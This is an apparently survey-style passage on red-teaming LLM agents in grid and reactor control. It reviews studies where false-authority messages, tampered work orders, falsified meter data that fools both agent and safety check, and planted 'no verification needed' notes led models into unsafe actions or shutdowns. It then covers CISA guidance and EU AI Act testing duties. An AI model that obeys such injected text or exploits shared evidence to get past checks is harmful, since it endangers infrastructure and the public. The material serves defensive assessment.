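Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 mini in the full test, which had 574 sessions per model. Haiku's lead in the replay test could be due to chance, since the best and worst models there differed by only five sessions. The full test is also closer to what a real attacker would do, because the recorded attacks in the replay test can't respond to what the new model writes.

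Lee and colleagues' selection of recordings probably lowered the replay figures too. They kept only sessions with at least three attacker turns, although almost all successful attacks succeed within three. A session ends when the plant loses a safety function, so this rule excluded the fastest successes. All four models are also small or inexpensive, so neither set of figures describes the strongest models of late 2026.

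The small overlap between the models' failures, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is no evidence that each model has its own distinctive weaknesses. Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one of the four models and none defeated all four. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, we would expect about 55 attacks to defeat at least one model and 0.02 to defeat all four. Replaying every attack several times against the same model would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

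They suggest requiring a panel of different models to agree on each action. Such a panel could have stopped all 50 attacks, but if luck explains many of the failures, four copies of one model might do nearly as well. The panel would also block a legitimate action whenever one member wrongly objected, and they did not measure how often this would happen.

### Guardrails that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional guardrails, including a two-person rule for high-impact actions and a signature check on incoming messages. Each figure below is the share of attacks that succeeded in about 72 sessions, first without the guardrails and then with all ten.

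| Starting state | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the same guardrails can protect one model and make another more vulnerable. The evidence for added vulnerability is weak, because a difference of ten points can easily arise by chance with 72 sessions. However, the configuration in the top row almost completely protected GPT-5.4 mini but left Claude Haiku 4.5 failing in over 40% of sessions. A vendor's figure for a set of guardrails is therefore a poor guide to how they would work with a different model.

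One possible reason is that the guardrails act on structured requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose. In the logs, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety advisor also approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4 mini's advisor rejected. Messages claiming false authority were the most effective kind overall, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The advisor always used the same model as the operators, so it may well have accepted the same false claims they did.

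### Trying each command on a copy of the grid

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes software that tests each proposed command on a digital copy of the grid before releasing it. Like *NetInjectBench*'s check of approval records, this software runs outside the language model.

Suppose a town uses 120 megawatts. A local generator supplies 30, and two parallel lines bring in the other 90. Line 1 carries 30 and line 2 carries 60. Rafy rated each line at 1.35 times its normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was higher. That rule gives ratings of 40.5 megawatts for line 1 and 81 for line 2. A tampered work order then persuades the agent to disconnect line 2.

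1. The agent proposes a command in a fixed format: open line 2. It has no credentials to operate the equipment itself.
2. The software checks that the line exists and that the command is complete. This command passes.
3. The software removes line 2 from its copy of the grid and solves $p = A^{\top}BA\,\theta$ for the voltage angles $\theta$. Here $p$ is the net power entering the grid at each point, $A$ records which points each line joins, and $B$ records how readily each line carries power. The flows are then $f = BA\,\theta$. Line 1 now carries all 90 megawatts.
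4. The software checks that the grid is still connected, that lines and generators are within their limits, and that the command doesn't cut off too many customers. Line 1 is far above its 40.5-megawatt rating.
5. The software blocks the command, names the overloaded line and refers the decision to a person. It also adds the decision to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so that later tampering is detectable.

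Rafy tested TwinGridShield on the IEEE 14-bus grid with 1,000 proposed commands, half of them under attack. A random program, not a language model, proposed the commands, and Rafy set it to pick unsafe ones 84% of the time under attack. It produced 421 unsafe commands in the 500 attack trials. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield blocked all 421 and none of the legitimate commands.

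This perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges. The test used the same calculation, grid data and limits as the program to decide which commands were unsafe, so their results had to match.

A second experiment put errors into the software's data. The table shows the share of truly unsafe commands that it then released.

| Error in the data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
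| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors in measured demand, up to this size | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| True line ratings lower than assumed by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Suppose the agent in the invented example proposes to cut the local generator's output by 10 megawatts. The lines would then carry 33.3 and 66.7 megawatts, which is within their assumed ratings. If the true ratings were 20% lower, at 32.4 and 64.8 megawatts, the command would overload both lines, but the software would still release it.

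The software still blocked no legitimate commands in this experiment, but Rafy tested only ratings that were too high. Ratings that were too low would presumably make it block some.

The software also can't check whether a command has a legitimate purpose, so a deceived agent could cut off customers up to the permitted amount. The limits don't include the N−1 rule, so an approved command could leave the grid one failure away from an overload.

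### When the checks share their evidence

Random errors are also a milder test than errors chosen by an attacker. Xia's voltage test showed that agreement between an agent and its safety check proves little when both rely on the same false measurements.

The same test shows that making the check stricter is a poor remedy, at least for requests close to the voltage limit.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
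| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the grid and a consistency test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, and ask the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| The same, and compare the estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| The same, and recalculate the voltage from independent meters | 3% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same four meter readings in different ways. Suppose the limit is 1.050, the true voltage is 1.046, and the attacker has lowered the estimate to 1.041. The request would raise the voltage by 0.008. Working from the estimate, the copy of the grid predicts 1.049 and approves the request. A meter reads 1.046. Comparing this reading with the estimate raises no alarm, because ordinary meter error of about 0.003 could explain the 0.005 difference. Adding the rise to the meter reading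 gives 1.054, which is over the limit, so the check rejects the request.

The attacker must not be able to influence which meters the check reads. Xia chose the meters where the request would raise the voltage most. When the check instead read the meters with the highest predicted voltage, the attacker could hide the critical location by lowering the voltage estimate there, and approvals of unsafe requests rose from 3% to 15%.

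With more readings, the check approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. With one meter, the full version of the check approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones.

Evidence that is unaffected by one fault may still be affected by another. The grid's records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, and both the copy of the grid and the interpretation of the meter readings rely on those records. With this error and no attacker, the check against the copy approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the meter check still approved 28%. Making part of the requested change first and comparing the measured response with the prediction reduced the share approved to 12%.

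The predicted rise also needs to be calculated from evidence independent of the installations' own reports. Xia initially used those reports, and an attack designed to defeat the full check got 87% of unsafe requests through.

### Agents that can read the independent meters

Xia then gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 access to the meters and labelled the source of each piece of data. No check could block their decisions. A simple program that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack. The three models caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, mostly because they used their access to read the meters and detected the higher voltages. They were also cautious with safe requests, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra output requested.

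This behaviour was not fully reliable. When the attacker added a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku caused two violations and Sonnet caused one across 87 unsafe requests. Xia's check would have blocked all three.

Xia also offered the check to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors. For these models, improving the check would probably help more than forcing them to use it. However, the attacker in these tests did not adapt to the models, so a more persuasive note might make compulsory checking more useful.

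### What an assessor has to test

An assessor has to test the channels as well as the model, because an agent's response depends on how much trust its instructions give the source. Habdank sent one model the same attack through channels with different descriptions. The model obeyed in every trial when its instructions described the channel as the source of its assignments, and refused in every trial when they described it as messages from a peer. Only some newer models resisted better. GPT-5.6 almost always began the shutdown the attack called for and GPT-6 almost never did, but Grok 4.7 still obeyed every time through the trusted channel.

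The table suggests a test for each part of such a system.

| Part | Test | Result that should worry the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Let an attacker adapt to this model in its actual role, and repeat each attack | The simulated plant becomes unsafe, even if only in some runs |
| Channels | Send the same message through each channel, including trusted ones | An outsider can reach a channel that the agent obeys |
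| Checking software | Judge its decisions with a separate, more detailed model of the plant, and introduce errors in ratings and records | It releases commands that the detailed model finds unsafe |
| Evidence | Trace every input of the check to its source, then falsify one source at a time | One false source misleads both the agent and the check |

The assessor then has to test the parts together, because *NRT-Bench*'s guardrails worked very differently with different models.

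### From simulators to real control rooms

A simulator can expose a design fault that also exists in a real plant. For example, if the agent and its check rely on the same solar reports, false reports can mislead both wherever they run. The percentages measured in simulation carry over to real plants much less well. Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract text simulator that does not reproduce reactor physics. Rafy invented the line ratings, and Xia used one local network with steady conditions.

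Models may also notice that they are in a simulation. In 75% of Habdank's episodes, Grok 4.7 referred to its surroundings as a simulation before the attack began. A model that thinks nobody is in danger might obey more readily than in a real plant, while one that suspects a safety test might obey less. The U.S. government is building more test facilities. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) presents Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and industrial control.

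The best-documented deployment is at the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's grid. Smart Energy International (2025), in *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform*, reported that a pilot, the first at a US grid operator, began in July 2025. The system, Genie, helps staff review requests to take equipment out of service. It began by finding the relevant passages in hundreds of documents on operating procedures, according to *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* (Latitude Media).

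Genie has since moved into daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel. Its author, Khuhro, is an executive at the company that supplies Genie. Each night its agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro gives no error rates and describes no attack tests. The owners of power stations and lines presumably write many of the requests, so an assessor could start by testing whether misleading text in a request makes the agents miss a problem.

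Other tools also advise people. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs grid studies and briefs operators, and Argonne National Laboratory has built a research assistant called GridMind. *Semantic Reasoning Meets Numerical Precision* (2025) presents research prototypes that find and correct grid problems without human intervention, but only on standard test grids. None of these accounts describes a language model sending commands to live equipment.

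Poor records are one obstacle to wider use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Such a utility would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

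## What official guidance and European law require

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises infrastructure operators to log what their AI systems read and do. Most utilities reportedly can't reconstruct this information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The voluntary guidance covers operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic lights. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

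### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies set out four principles:

- Understand AI, including its risks, how to develop it securely and how to train staff to work with it.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, or whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance and testing.
- Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The US National Security Agency, a co-author, states the second principle more bluntly in its own summary, which advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

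Testing should start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic systems not in service, and only then to live ones. Operators should check for delays and for conflicts with existing equipment. They should also attack their own AI systems regularly and include adversarial inputs and poisoned data in their lists of threats.

The agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. For example, Shen and colleagues' detector for false traffic reports could raise about five false alarms an hour at its highest false-alarm rate. If someone attacked the junction once a month, that would be about 3,600 false alarms for each real attack.

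Operators should also set thresholds at which an AI system hands control back to conventional automation or to people. At the junction in Cologne, a badly chosen threshold would help the attacker. Suppose the city switches to its fixed timer whenever the average wait exceeds 12 seconds. Ten false vehicles per lane raise the wait to 15.4 seconds, which triggers the switch, and the wait under the timer is 38.9 seconds. The operator therefore has to test the fallback and compare its performance with that of the controller under attack.

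The agencies say that people remain ultimately responsible for physical safety. They advise against letting AI control equipment without human involvement, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, which resembles Xia's use of independent voltage meters.

CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a model may be unreliable or may invent plausible but false information. They list prompt injection as a separate risk. It is unclear what counts as a "safety decision". For example, an agent that reviews requests to disconnect power lines makes no decision itself, but if it misses a conflict, a person may approve a dangerous request.

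The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. Such designs make it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI system to reach the equipment. However, false measurements can still reach the AI system along with the true ones and lead to bad advice.

### What the guidance leaves open

The guidance sets no attack budget, no measure of damage and no pass mark. Its only numerical targets, such as cutting downtime by 25% and using no more than 80% of network bandwidth, are in a fictional example about generator maintenance, and none concerns an attacker.

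An operator could therefore follow the advice on attacking its own systems and learn very little. For example, an operator who tried only stock injection phrases on the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested would have missed the agents' weakness to false diagnoses.

The agencies warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

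### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, is mainly responsible for complying. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

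The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or its surroundings, and must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality breaches and flaws in the model.

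It isn't obvious how this applies to a false traffic report. The Cologne controller gave a green light to an approach with a long reported queue, as it was trained to do. Its provider could argue that the model made no mistake and that the fault lay in the city's radio equipment. But Article 15 covers the whole system, and an outsider did change the system's output.

The article also has a rule on feedback loops, but it applies only to systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The rule doesn't cover a controller with a fixed policy, even though such a controller's actions also affect its next measurement.

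### Which controllers count as high-risk

A controller can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, or if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

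The definition of "safety component" therefore matters, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed it in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

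A grid agent that prevents overloads probably qualifies as high-risk, and Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management that way. A program that picks video bitrates almost certainly doesn't qualify. A traffic-light controller is harder to classify. If it can only choose among safe phases, its failures mostly cause delay, so its provider could describe it as performance optimisation, but a jam as bad as the one Chen and colleagues simulated could also hold up an ambulance. The classification depends on how much harm a failure could do, which a provider may not know if it has never searched for damaging inputs.

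The 2026 amendment moved most of the requirements for AI in industrial machinery to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching rules to that law that apply by 2 August 2028.

### The new dates

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Critical infrastructure falls under the 2 December 2027 date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the negotiations.

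A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private grid company could therefore install an unchanged 2027 design in the 2030s, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It's unclear whether retraining a controller on attacks would count as a significant change. If it did, a provider could avoid the new requirements by not fixing a known weakness.

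Providers can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This route does not cover accuracy or robustness.

### Standards that are not ready

Article 15 doesn't specify any tests. Harmonised standards are meant to provide the detail, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and other areas. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

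The high-risk rules were postponed partly because standards were late. In September 2026, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. Standards for risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development.

The most relevant draft here is the cybersecurity one, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). It went out for comment in May, and the consultation was due to end on 14 July, according to the draft's Lithuanian listing (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. According to the summary from DIN (2026), the German standards body, the standard will set objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves a given goal. Such criteria would be more definite than "appropriate", but they need not include a limit on how much damage an attack may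 do.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the consultation result is positive. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, so the first edition of a standard could still contain a weak test that a reviewer pointed out.

### Article 55 and the model underneath

Unlike Article 15, which concerns systems with an intended use, Article 55 concerns general-purpose models before anyone knows everything that customers will build with them. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, and requires their providers to carry out adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both articles.

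Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires adversarial testing of the models it covers, but Article 15 will not apply to a grid agent built on such a model until December 2027. The Commission oversees general-purpose models, and its AI Office also oversees many systems whose maker built the underlying model. The 2026 amendment excludes critical infrastructure systems from the AI Office's oversight, so national authorities supervise a grid agent even if one company made both the agent and the model.

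### A grid operator buys an agent

Suppose a grid operator buys an agent that reviews requests to take power lines out of service. A software vendor built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. Contractors write the requests, which include a free-text description of the work. The model's provider has tested the model against planted instructions and reports that 0.5% of attempts succeed.

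A contractor who submits one malicious request a day makes 365 attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.995^{365} \approx 84\%.$$

The provider knows the 0.5% but not the 365. The operator can work out how many requests a contractor may send but can't see how the model was tested. The 0.5% may also be wrong for this agent. In one of Habdank's tests, the same attack always succeeded or always failed, depending on how the agent's instructions described the channel.

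| Party | What it could test | What it needs from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Adaptive attacks on the model, including white-box attacks | The kinds of text outsiders can write, the agent's permitted actions and the number of attempts an outsider gets |
| Agent vendor | The model together with its instructions, tools and checks, on a simulated grid | From the provider: attack results, known failures, notice of model changes and permission to run attacks. From the operator: the input channels and the outcomes to prevent |
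| Grid operator | Which fields carry outsiders' text, whether one false source misleads both the agent and its checks, and whether staff notice | The trust the agent gives each channel, its logs and a way to switch it off |

The AI Act requires some of this exchange. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. This applies even to free, open-source general-purpose models, and the European Union added fines for breaches in 2026. But the agreement does not cover the operator's list of input channels, which has to go in the other direction.

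The operator may also have good reasons to withhold some information. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and schematics are highly valuable to attackers, and they advise against giving sensitive data to externally hosted models. The operator could instead describe the types of field and who can write to them. The vendor could then test the agent on an invented grid with the same channels.

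An operator who turns a general office agent into a high-risk grid agent may become its legal provider and take on the Article 15 duties. The original provider must then share documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be made high-risk.

### Fixed tests or flexible principles

Flexible principles make sense because these controllers differ so much, for example in how much delay they can tolerate. Fixed tests can also favour the wrong product. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 would have met a pass mark of 1% on the fixed injections and Claude Sonnet 5 would not, although adaptive attacks succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.5.

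The argument for fixed tests is that a provider who chooses its own test can choose an easy one. Tjhay and colleagues' grid controller mostly kept more than 90% of its normal reward under one attack and less than 30% under another. A provider could truthfully report only the first result, and neither a buyer nor an authority could tell from the word "appropriate" that that result was not enough.

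Regulators could prescribe a test procedure without specifying which attacks to use. They could require each provider to state, before testing, the attacker's access, budget and knowledge, how damage will be measured, and the baseline. The provider would then have to test with an attacker that adapts, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Someone would still have to decide how much damage is acceptable, and for blackouts a grid regulator is better placed to do that than a body writing a standard for every kind of AI system.
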